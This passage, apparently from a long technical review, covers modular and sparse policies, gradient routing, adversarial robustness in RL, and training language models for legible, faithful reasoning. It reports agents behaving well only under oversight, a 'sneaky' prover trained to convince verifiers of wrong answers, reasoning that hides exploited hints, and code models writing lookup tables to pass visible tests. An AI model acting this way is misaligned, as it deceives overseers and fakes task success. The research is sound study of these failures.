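The published version extends the Louvain algorithm instead. It favours groups that are isolated from the rest of the network and whose neurons have correlated activations. The correlations help to join parts of a module that are in different layers, because a neuron tends to vary with the neurons that feed it. But they can also mislead, because if the goal and a ball are usually in the same direction, the neurons that respond to them will be correlated even if they affect the agent's moves separately.

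### Switching a module off

Even a well-isolated module may not specialise in one function. Béna and Goodman, in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, found that separating the parts of a network doesn't generally guarantee that they specialise unless the separation is extreme. Soligo and colleagues therefore test each module by changing its weights in the trained network and watching what the agent does.

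Soligo and colleagues disable a module by setting all its weights to a large negative number. Setting them to zero might not disable the module's actions, because an action whose logit is zero can still be likely. For example, if the logits for up and down are both −2 and those for left and right are both 0, the agent moves left or right 88% of the time. Large negative weights are meant to make the disabled actions' logits very low. However, a negative weight turns a negative signal into a positive one, so anyone repeating the test would need to check that the logits fall. Soligo and colleagues also try negating a module's weights, which keeps their sizes but reverses their effects.

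Disabling a module made the agent move along that module's axis much less often and did not increase failures along the other axes. An animation on the project page for *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* shows an agent that can no longer move left or right but still avoids the balls by moving up and down.

Silencing a module that includes the output neurons for left and right should stop those moves whatever its other neurons do, so the continued dodging is the more informative result. It shows that the up and down decisions don't depend on this module. In the three-dimensional task, disabling modules reduced the return by 36% according to the paper's text and by about 40% according to its table. A good control would disable an equal number of randomly chosen hidden neurons.

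A large drop in performance after removing a module doesn't show that the module has a separate function. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers modulo 59, and three modules formed. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. They concluded that the modules work together in something like a majority vote. They also found that tiny changes to the initial weights, with a standard deviation of one millionth, noticeably altered the final network. An engineer who retrains a policy will therefore probably need to identify and test its modules again.

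Modules are less useful when a task has no separate parts. In early experiments with Pong, the network formed only one module, and its sparse connections were more informative than its modular structure. The remaining input connections showed that the network relied on the opponent's paddle, the same shortcut Delfosse and colleagues had found in their SCoBots. Soligo and colleagues also used their method to find an agent that had learned a false proxy for its task, and they corrected the agent by changing its inputs.

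### Choosing where a skill is learned

With the connection cost, the trainer can't choose what each module will do. She might want one module per obstacle and get one per axis. Gradient routing gives her that choice by controlling which training examples update which part of the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, replace the activations $h$ of a layer with

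$$\tilde h = m\odot h + (1-m)\odot \text{stop}(h)$$

where $m$ is a mask chosen for each training example, and $\text{stop}(h)$ has the same value as $h$ but lets no gradient through. The mask has no effect on the network's output, because $\tilde h$ always equals $h$. During backpropagation, the gradient reaching $h$ is multiplied by $m$. Where $m$ is 0, the example can't update the weights behind that activation by this route.

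Cloud and colleagues tested this on an agent in a 5-by-5 grid with a diamond and a ghost. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one, or after 32 steps. The trainer wants the agent to go to the diamond, but can find out which square it reached only if that square is under *oversight*. Each square has a fixed probability of being under oversight. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only when checked.

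The policy contains a diamond expert, a ghost expert and a gate that sets how much each contributes. If the agent reaches a diamond under oversight, the update goes to the diamond expert but not the ghost expert, and the gate learns to choose the diamond expert. If it reaches a ghost under oversight, the update goes to the ghost expert instead, and the gate learns to choose that one. Episodes without oversight update the whole network as usual. After training, the user switches off the ghost expert and lets the diamond expert act alone.

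The two main baselines were naive training and data filtering. Naive training gave a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other final square. The agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek out nearby ghosts otherwise. Data filtering used only episodes where the trainer could see the outcome, and the agent failed to learn however long training continued. With 5% oversight, the diamond expert did about as well as these baselines did with six times as much, and it still beat them at 1%.

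Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call *absorption*. Once the diamond expert has learned from the labelled episodes, it also helps the agent reach diamonds in the unlabelled ones. The rest of the network is then under less pressure to learn the same skill, and further training strengthens the expert that already has it.

They acknowledge that the experiment is simple and narrow, and that gradient routing in general is sensitive to which data the trainer routes and where. The policy must also still work when one module is missing. That is easy when the modules represent alternative destinations, but a driving policy that lost its module for estimating speed would probably drive badly.

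With gradient routing, the user knows which expert pursues diamonds because she trained it to do so, but each expert is still an opaque network. She also needs labels for at least some episodes, while the connection cost doesn't need any labels.

### Sparsity in larger networks

The evidence on connection costs comes from very small networks. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. The error on one mathematical formula rose about elevenfold but was still small. They say it is unclear whether their method works at a larger scale.

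OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives some evidence from language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining *circuit* was about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar loss on the training text. When they instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell severely.

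This comparison holds the loss constant, but not the model's size or computing time. A sparse model probably needs many more neurons to reach the same loss, and graphics cards save little time on zeros scattered through a large matrix. The result therefore suggests that sparsity doesn't have to reduce performance if the model can be made larger, but it doesn't show that this takes little extra computation.

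A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), describes such models as retaining "some language modeling capability", which suggests their capability is limited. It finds that a substantial fraction of the models' nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

These models learned to predict text. A reinforcement-learning policy may be harder to make sparse, because a connection that looks useless in the first room of a game may be needed in the third, which the agent hasn't reached yet. Pruning late, as Soligo and colleagues do, reduces this risk, but the connection cost penalizes connections before then.

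The OpenAI researchers also train *bridges*, linear maps that translate between the activations of an existing dense model and those of a sparse one. An engineer could in principle keep a dense policy that performs well and study a sparse partner, though the sparse network would only be a proxy for the dense one.

### What a module shows that a saliency map doesn't

Suppose one of three balls is just to the right of the agent, and the agent moves up. A good saliency map would mark that ball's coordinates, showing an engineer what mattered for this move but not what the agent would do if the ball were somewhere else. A module diagram is the same for every observation, so it doesn't show which ball prompted the move. It does show which module's neurons control up and down, and disabling the other module shows whether the agent can dodge without it.

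Sparsity can also make it possible to prove that an input doesn't matter. If pruning has removed every path from an input to the actions, that input can't affect the policy in any situation. A zero on a gradient map, by contrast, applies only to tiny changes at one observation.

A label such as "left/right module" is much less detailed than a rule. To find out how close a ball has to be before the agent moves away, someone would still have to trace the remaining weights or test many positions. As with decision trees, the diagrams are readable partly because each input has a name, so with images the trainer would probably have to extract objects or concepts first. Soligo and colleagues did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether their modules help people predict what an agent will do.

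## Changing what the agent sees in training

A trainer can change the observations the agent learns from instead of changing the network through pruning or modules. One way is to give the agent more varied situations, so that it has to recognise objects instead of memorising scenes. Another is to train as if an adversary could alter each observation slightly, so that the agent learns not to rely on faint pixel patterns. The best-known adversarial methods also add a term to the loss.

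### More levels, clearer features

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the far left and earns its only reward by collecting a coin on the far right. The agent dies if it touches an obstacle. The game generates each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can control how many levels an agent trains on.

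In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues used CoinRun to study when the features inside a policy network become interpretable. They trained small convolutional networks with PPO and examined the third of five convolutional layers, because they could make little sense of the others.

1. Estimate how much each unit in the layer contributes to the network's value estimate. They used integrated gradients, which average the gradient while scaling the layer's activations up from zero and then multiply it by the activations.
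2. Compress the layer's 32 channels into eight directions. Each direction counts as one feature.
3. Look at where each feature contributes in many game frames. It counts as interpretable if it keeps marking the same kind of object and its effect on the value makes sense. A coin should raise the value, for example, and background scenery should not matter.

They trained two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers scored every agent's features without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table shows the averages of their scores and of the agents' results.

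| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so training performance alone would not have revealed the difference between them. The value estimate of the agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly through each level. This agent had apparently memorised how many steps remained, and its features marked irrelevant background objects.

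The scores are subjective. For one of the 100-level agents, one researcher judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. Hilton and colleagues also admit that the smooth value estimates could have revealed which agents had trained on few levels, and that they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. Still, a rise from under 20% to over 80% is too large for noisy scoring alone to explain.

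They also checked some labels by editing a trained network. To blind it to a feature with direction $v$, they multiplied the activations passed to the next layer by

$$I - \frac{vv^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

which removes the part of the activations that lies along $v$. Removing the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, and failures from other causes hardly changed. The label was therefore right, but it wasn't the whole story. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

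### What would refute the diversity hypothesis?

Hilton and colleagues proposed that a network tends to form interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as objects, if and only if its training data varies enough at that level. CoinRun randomises the positions of objects but uses only a small set of images for them. This would explain why the researchers found clear features for objects but not for textures or combinations of objects. They called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

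If an agent trained on a few hundred levels had mostly clear features, that would count against the "only if" half. Adding levels increased both variety and generalisation, so the existing data can't separate their effects. The most useful experiment would keep the number of levels at 1,000 and improve generalisation in some other way, such as by penalising large weights. If the features became clear, generalisation would be what matters, and variety would be one way to get it.

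The "if" half of the hypothesis is harder to refute. Hilton and colleagues don't claim that it always holds, since a feature must also be relevant to the task. They retrained an agent on randomly generated object images and tried adding noise, but images optimised to activate its units still showed only featureless clouds of colour. They suggest that this variety didn't help because the agent could still win using simple visual shortcuts. That is plausible, but if any failure can be blamed on the wrong kind of variety, the hypothesis predicts very little. To test it fairly, researchers would have to specify in advance which variety the task requires.

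The scoring method also favours features that mark objects. For example, a network that infers "about 50 steps remain" from the scenery would score badly, even though the concept is easy to understand.

No study seems to have tested the hypothesis directly in another game. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* applies a similar small network to Heist, a game of keys and locked doors, but it analyses only one network in one environment, so it can't show how interpretability changes with variety. It names replication elsewhere as the most critical future work.

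Later experiments with CoinRun showed a limit of clear features. When the coin is always at the far right in training, agents learn to run right. If the coin is somewhere else in the test, they still avoid obstacles competently but run past the coin. Training on thousands of levels doesn't prevent this, because the obstacles and platforms vary but the coin is always at the end of the level. A network can therefore have a clear coin feature that raises its value estimate even though its policy isn't pursuing the coin.

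### Training against an adversary

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the second approach as a game between an agent and an adversary. The adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a state $\nu(s)$ chosen from an allowed set $B(s)$. The agent then takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, but the environment continues from the true state. A car with a faulty position sensor, for example, steers by the wrong reading but moves from its actual position. For images, $B(s)$ usually contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$.

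A policy that is optimal without an adversary can be the worst choice when there is one. Zhang and colleagues construct a task with three states and two actions, where the adversary can disguise any state as any other. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the ordinary best policy has a value of 100 without the adversary and zero with it, because the adversary can always make it take the wrong action. Choosing actions at random has a value of 50 in both cases. Always choosing the first action has a value of 100 from two of the states and zero from the third, so no policy is best from every state with the adversary.

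The random policy can't be fooled because it ignores its input, so robustness alone doesn't show that a policy depends on sensible things.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the adversary can lower the value of a policy by at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\;\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

where the total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference that the disguise can make to the probability of any set of actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of the distance is about 19,800 times the largest reward. Like the earlier bound on a distilled student's return, it is informative only for very small differences, here a distance below about 1%. It is better read as a reason to keep the distance small than as a guarantee.

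Naive adversarial training, which simply attacks the agent while it learns, worked badly. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, attacking half the training steps cut PPO's return without an attack from 3,168 to 174. Zhang and colleagues instead let the agent collect normal experience and add a penalty, called a regulariser, to the loss:

$$\kappa\sum_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

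Each training step has to find the worst $\hat s$ for each observation before it updates the weights. The search can't start at $s$, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues either take noisy gradient steps or use a *convex relaxation*, which computes an upper bound on the divergence without searching. For an agent that learns action values (a DQN), the penalty applies when some $\hat s$ could bring another action's value close to or above that of the preferred action. They call the resulting agents SA-PPO and SA-DQN, with SA short for "state-adversarial".

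*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that the earlier paper gave no explicit algorithm for solving the game itself. Its method alternates between training the agent and training an adversary.

### How this differs from a gradient penalty

A gradient penalty measures the slope at $s$, while the regulariser covers every state within $\varepsilon$ of $s$. Suppose a policy with two actions has log-odds of $100\max(0,\,s-0.05)$. At $s=0$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient penalty does nothing. But if $\varepsilon=0.1$, an adversary can raise the log-odds from 0 to 5 and the probability of the first action from 50% to 99.3%. This gives a KL divergence of 1.81, and training with the regulariser adjusts the weights to reduce it.

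They also differ in which slopes they penalise most, even where the policy is smooth. The penalty on $\log\pi$ measures the effect of small random noise, as the Fisher-information derivation showed, whereas the adversary moves every pixel in the most harmful direction at once. For example, two policies might have linear log-odds and the same probabilities at $s$, but one gives a single pixel a weight of 1 and the other gives 6,400 pixels a weight of 1/80 each. The squared weights sum to 1 in both cases, so the gradient penalty is the same. But the adversary can shift the log-odds by $\varepsilon$ in the first policy and by $80\varepsilon$ in the second, which makes the regulariser about 6,400 times larger for the second policy when $\varepsilon$ is small.

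Training against this adversary should therefore favour policies that depend on few pixels, and so have sparser saliency maps. It doesn't ensure that those pixels are relevant.

### RADIAL

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced RADIAL, which uses cheaper bounds. It tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. If a unit computes $3s_1-2s_2$ and each input can move by 0.1, the unit can move by at most 0.5. Repeating this layer by layer gives a lower bound $\underline Q$ and an upper bound $\overline Q$ for each action's value. If $a$ is the action the agent took, the extra loss is

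$$\sum_y D_y\,\max\Big(0,\;\overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 D_y\Big), \qquad D_y=\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big)$$

Suppose that braking for a truck is worth 10, steering around it 9.9 and accelerating 2, and that an adversary could move each value by 5 in either direction. Accelerating then adds $8\times(7-5+4)=48$ to the loss, while steering adds only about 1. Training therefore concentrates on keeping the agent from choosing to accelerate, which would cause a crash.

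The table compares an ordinary DQN with both robust methods, which used $\varepsilon = 1/255$ in training. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the returns under PGD attacks with $\varepsilon = 1/255$ and $\varepsilon = 5/255$.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1,326 / 30 / 0 | 1,238 / 1,237 / 1,130 | 1,350 / 1,350 / 1,183 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 / 0 | 30.0 / 30.0 / 27.7 | 33.2 / 33.4 / 29.1 |
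| Pong | 21 / −21 / −21 | 21 / 21 / −20 | 21 / 21 / 21 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 / 0 / 0 | 45,870 / 44,300 / 3,350 | 44,495 / 44,445 / 23,820 |

Changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255 ruins the ordinary agent's performance in every game. The same attack barely affects the robust agents, and RADIAL also performs fairly well under changes five times as large. Oikarinen and colleagues report that training took 17 hours in total for RADIAL and 35 for SA-DQN.

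The effect on normal return is less consistent in robot control. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a simulated humanoid, ordinary PPO scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks, while SA-PPO scored 6,624 and 6,074 in the same two conditions. But on half-cheetah, Oikarinen and colleagues report normal returns of 5,566 for ordinary PPO, 4,724 for RADIAL and 4,175 for SA-PPO.

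Oikarinen and colleagues also trained agents on 200 levels of CoinRun and tested them on new ones. Ordinary PPO scored 8.31 on levels like those in training and 6.65 on new ones, while RADIAL scored 7.12 and 6.66. The gap is smaller with RADIAL only because its training score is lower, so adversarial training doesn't seem to replace variety in the training levels. Nobody appears to have scored these agents' features as Hilton and colleagues did. Doing so would show whether robustness can make features clearer when an agent trains on few levels.

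*Breaking the Barrier* (2024) improves on these results with smoothed agents, which base their decisions on noisy copies of the observation. The basic version beat RADIAL-DQN under attack in most settings but not in RoadRunner, where combining smoothing with RADIAL's training solved the problem.

### Do robust policies have clearer saliency maps?

The direct evidence on policies comes mainly from Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, who compared ordinary and SA-DQN agents on four Atari games. She set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much value the agent would lose by taking the action it then preferred:

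$$K(i,j) = Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a_{ij})$$

Here $a^*$ is the original action and $a_{ij}$ is the action chosen after pixel $(i,j)$ is changed. To measure how concentrated a map is, she divided the sum of its scores by the square root of the sum of their squares. If $n$ pixels have equal scores and the rest score zero, this ratio is $\sqrt n$, so its square gives an equivalent number of important pixels.

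| Game | Equivalent pixels, ordinary | Equivalent pixels, SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

The robust agents' maps are much sparser, as the calculation with 6,400 pixels suggests. But $K$ is zero unless changing a single pixel changes the action, and robust training makes such changes rare. An agent that tracks the ball using dozens of pixels, none of which can change the action alone, would have an almost blank map.

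Sparser maps weren't always easier to understand. In Freeway, the ordinary agent's map covered the area where it plays, while the robust agent's map was a regular grid, possibly caused by the spacing of the convolutional filters. In BankHeist, both agents' maps marked part of the fuel gauge. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a sensible map either, since the ordinary agent's map in RoadRunner marked an area the player can't enter.

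Korkmaz tried a second map based on the cross-entropy between the action probabilities before and after each change. Its concentration ratio was almost exactly 84 for nearly every agent, the value a uniform map of 84 by 84 pixels would give. This is probably because cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the policy's own entropy, which adds the same amount to every pixel. The KL divergence alone would be a better measure for anyone repeating this.

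*ARB4WM* (2026) provides a little more evidence on policies. It covers parts of the image to map which regions four world-model agents are sensitive to, before and during attacks. Some attacks moved one agent's salient regions from the task to the background, while another agent often stayed sensitive to the area around the robot arm and its target. The maps are only illustrations because they come from one frame of one task.

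For image models, the evidence is more favourable but also mostly visual. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) reports that robustly trained networks had much less noisy gradient maps on small photographs, and that the maps matched the objects better. It cites earlier work linking this match to robustness, at least in some synthetic settings. But a map that resembles the image isn't necessarily faithful, as the dispute over guided backpropagation showed. Cleaner gradients may also lead to robustness, since Xing and colleagues set out to clean up a policy's gradients and made it more robust. Nobody appears to have compared the plain gradient maps of SA-DQN or RADIAL agents with those of ordinary agents, although the trained SA-DQN agents are public.

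### Brightness, blur and rotation

Korkmaz also looked for the smallest change that would alter an agent's action. For ordinary agents this change was mostly fine-grained noise, and for SA-DQN agents it was more often a broad one across the image. She suggests that adversarial training removes some sensitivities but creates others.

A network with two neighbouring pixels as input shows how this can happen. Suppose training changes their weights from $(5,-5)$ to $(1,1)$. An adversary who can move each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ could shift the original output by as much as $10\varepsilon$, but can shift the new one by only $2\varepsilon$. However, brightening both pixels by $b$ didn't change the original output, and it adds $2b$ to the new one.

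Korkmaz also reports overcoming SA-DQN's defence with changes smaller than 1/255. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' result for Freeway, where they proved that no change of that size could alter any action the agent took. Gradient masking can't explain Zhang and colleagues' result, because the proof doesn't depend on an attack. Korkmaz may have tested a different version of SA-DQN, since the one trained with PGD instead of convex relaxation had no such proofs.

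Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, then tested ordinary changes to the image that can be made without knowledge of the agent, such as rotating it by 3 degrees in Pong. The table shows how much of the possible return each agent lost, averaged over ten runs.

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
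|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 88% | 96% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression artefacts | 96% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Perspective | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Blur | 0.3% | 99% | 98% | 81% | 90% | 100% |
| Rotation | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Shift | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures don't support Korkmaz's conclusion that adversarially trained agents are less robust than ordinary ones. Nearly every agent's performance collapses, and the one large difference favours SA-DQN, which blur barely affected in BankHeist. Korkmaz had used the same settings to defeat ordinary agents, so the adversarially trained ones could hardly do worse.

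She bases her conclusion on curves in which she varied the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness made an adversarially trained agent's performance collapse almost completely but had a negligible effect on an ordinary agent. If pixels run from 0 to 255, even the smallest of these shifts is about three times the size that the robust methods trained against, so the collapse doesn't contradict the robustness claimed for those methods. But a user would still want to know that a slightly brighter screen can make a "robust" agent fail when an ordinary one still works. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that, according to Korkmaz's 2022 work, adversarially trained agents remain sensitive to some of the same directions as ordinary ones.

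*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts that such changes reveal SA-DQN's brittleness but disputes that they are all imperceptible, since people can easily see a 3-degree rotation in Pong. It also points out that these changes don't alter what matters in the game, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle. In its experiments, a defence that cleans observations with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, coped with blur, brightness changes and small rotations. The diffusion model needed further training on randomly rotated images to handle large rotations.

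Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that RADIAL covers only small changes to individual pixels, and they list brightness and contrast as future work. Until a method covers those too, a trainer who wants a policy to ignore lighting should probably vary the lighting during training and test brightness separately from adversarial noise.

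## Rewarding language models for readable reasoning

The policies discussed so far act on images or short lists of numbers. A language model trained by reinforcement learning is also a policy. Its observation $s$ is the text so far, its action $a$ is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability it gives that token. On a maths problem, the trainer might give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the model then has to learn many token choices from a single reward at the end.

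Saliency maps don't help much with language models. Each token the model writes needs its own map, with a gradient-based score for every earlier token, so a 2,000-token solution would need 2,000 maps with about two million scores in total. Even a good map might highlight the words "three times as old" without showing whether the model multiplied or divided. People therefore read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. A trainer can try to make this text easier to check or a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

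### A prover and a weaker verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the *prover*, to write solutions to grade-school maths problems that a much smaller model, the *verifier*, could check. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The prover was told at random to be either *helpful* or *sneaky*. Its goal in both roles was to convince the verifier, with a correct solution when helpful and a wrong one when sneaky.

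1. Collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct.
2. Train a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem.
3. Reset the prover to its original weights and train it in both roles with PPO, using the new verifier's scores.
4. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round.

The reward depends on how far a solution's score is above or below the average score in a batch of attempts at the same problem in the same role. The table gives an invented example.

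| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward, helpful | Reward, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | +3 | +3 | −3 |
| Wrong, convincing | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −3 | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution that doesn't convince the verifier therefore earns no more reward than a wrong solution that doesn't convince it. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect the two roles developed different styles and the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of the mistakes.

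The sneaky prover is meant to make the verifier harder to fool. In the first round, it easily found wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The next verifier trained on those solutions, so the same trick stopped working, and later sneaky provers needed more training steps to find a new one.

The verifier's size matters too. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. When the two were equally large, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues say that badly chosen settings could explain both failures.

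### Could people check the solutions?

Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They collected nearly 16,000 judgements.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training a model on correctness alone made its solutions longer and eventually almost unintelligible, partly because the model solved each problem in several ways. People took longer to judge these solutions and made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised ones. After prover-verifier training, the helpful prover was much better at maths than the original model, and people could judge its solutions about as well as the original model's.

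The 45-second limit means the test partly measures length, because a long solution can be clear and still take more time than that to read. The experiment therefore can't show whether people with more time would have had the same difficulty.

According to the paper's abstract, people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot study with 10 people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. If the result is right, the method also produces a model that is increasingly good at fooling people with wrong solutions.

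### The legibility tax

Prover-verifier training raised accuracy about half as much as training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give final accuracies of 60% for prover-verifier training and 80% for training on correctness alone, which would mean that the original model scored about 40%.

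Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem without a readability constraint and training another to rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They first trained a solver for correctness, then a translator to turn its solutions into text that a smaller verifier could check. When the solver is wrong, the reward penalises the translator for being more convincing than average.

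| Model | Accuracy on grade-school maths |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator's accuracy isn't surprising, because its reward requires it to keep the solver's answer. Kim and Lee ran no human test, so we don't know whether the translations are easier for people to check. They also concede that the ordinary prover might have scored higher if it could have reasoned before writing its proof.

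In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito looked for a similar trade-off in 12 existing models. They gave the first part of a model's reasoning to a much weaker model, let it finish the problem, and averaged its accuracy over different cut-off points. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning on maths, science and logic, more accurate models tended to be slightly less helpful to the weaker models (a correlation of −0.39).

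The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so the paper's claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest for helpfulness is too strong. The 12 models also differ in size, training data and many other ways, so the comparison can't show that training for accuracy caused the differences in helpfulness.

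### Legible reasoning may not be faithful

Reasoning is *legible* if a reader can follow and check it, and *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the answer. Suppose a model has memorized from its training data that 17 × 24 is 408, then writes out the multiplication anyway. The reasoning is legible and correct but not faithful, because the multiplication didn't produce the answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that reasoning can also be faithful but wrong, if it accurately records a mistake.

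Prover-verifier training aims only at legibility. Kirchner and colleagues say that it lets people verify a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". That is enough for a maths problem, because a valid proof is valid however the model found it, but not for someone who wants to know whether a model fixed a program or found a way to cheat the tests. When Kim and Lee call their translator faithful, they mean only that its final answer matches the solver's.

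There is plenty of evidence that written reasoning can be unfaithful. *TRACE* (2026) cites findings that models' answers can stay the same when researchers cut short or corrupt the reasoning, and that reasoning models usually don't mention the hints they exploited.

Several groups have tried to reward faithfulness directly. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model's reasoning when it helps another model predict how the first would respond to changed inputs. This test is demanding because reasoning that leaves out the real cause of an answer should lead to wrong predictions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that control robots. It trains a critic to label five links in each piece of reasoning as consistent or inconsistent, checks the critic on 250 held-out annotations,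 and uses the critic's labels as a reward.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) penalises invented steps in small models' reasoning, using 8,000 training questions that each require several facts. It reports a 1.73% improvement in answer faithfulness over the best alternative. But a model can avoid inventing facts and still leave out what determined its answer, so results on "faithfulness" may not be comparable.

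### Changing the update instead of the reward

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) change which parts of the text update the weights, without changing the reward. They want information to reach the answer through the written reasoning, because if the answer depends directly on the prompt, the reasoning may leave out what caused the answer.

One of their measures is a kind of saliency map for text. Let $g_t$ be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to token $t$'s embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. The measure of direct dependence on the prompt is

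$$\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{prompt}} g_t}{\sum_{t\in\text{all}} g_t}$$

A second measure puts the reasoning tokens in the numerator. Because both measures are ratios, they are less affected when gradients shrink in a confident model. But they add up gradients without dividing by the number of tokens, so longer reasoning can score better even if no single step matters more.

Jia and colleagues checked their measures on two models whose answers changed when the question included a hint. Four other language models judged that one acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%. The gradient measures ranked the two correctly, but this is only weak support, since a useless measure would do so half the time.

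Their most successful method, CoT Gradient, lets only the reasoning tokens update the weights directly. If $X$ holds a layer's inputs, $W$ its weights and $b$ its constant terms, and $m$ is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for the rest, the layer computes

$$(X\odot m)\,W + \big(X\odot(1-m)\big)\,\text{stop}(W) + b$$

As in gradient routing, $\text{stop}$ leaves the output unchanged but blocks the gradient. Of the other three methods, one blocks attention from the answer to the prompt, another blocks only the gradient through that attention, and the third trains the model against an FGSM-style perturbation of its internal representation of the prompt.

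Jia and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks:

- **Arithmetic with a hint that is right 75% of the time.** Ordinary training taught a 1-billion-parameter model to follow wrong hints without mentioning them. All four methods made it mention the hinted number more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the hint was wrong.
- **Repairing code, with a reward for passing visible tests.** Models with 4 and 12 billion parameters learned to write lookup tables that give the expected outputs for those tests. In the smaller model, every method passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. CoT Gradient and two of the other methods made the lookup tables appear in the reasoning much more often.
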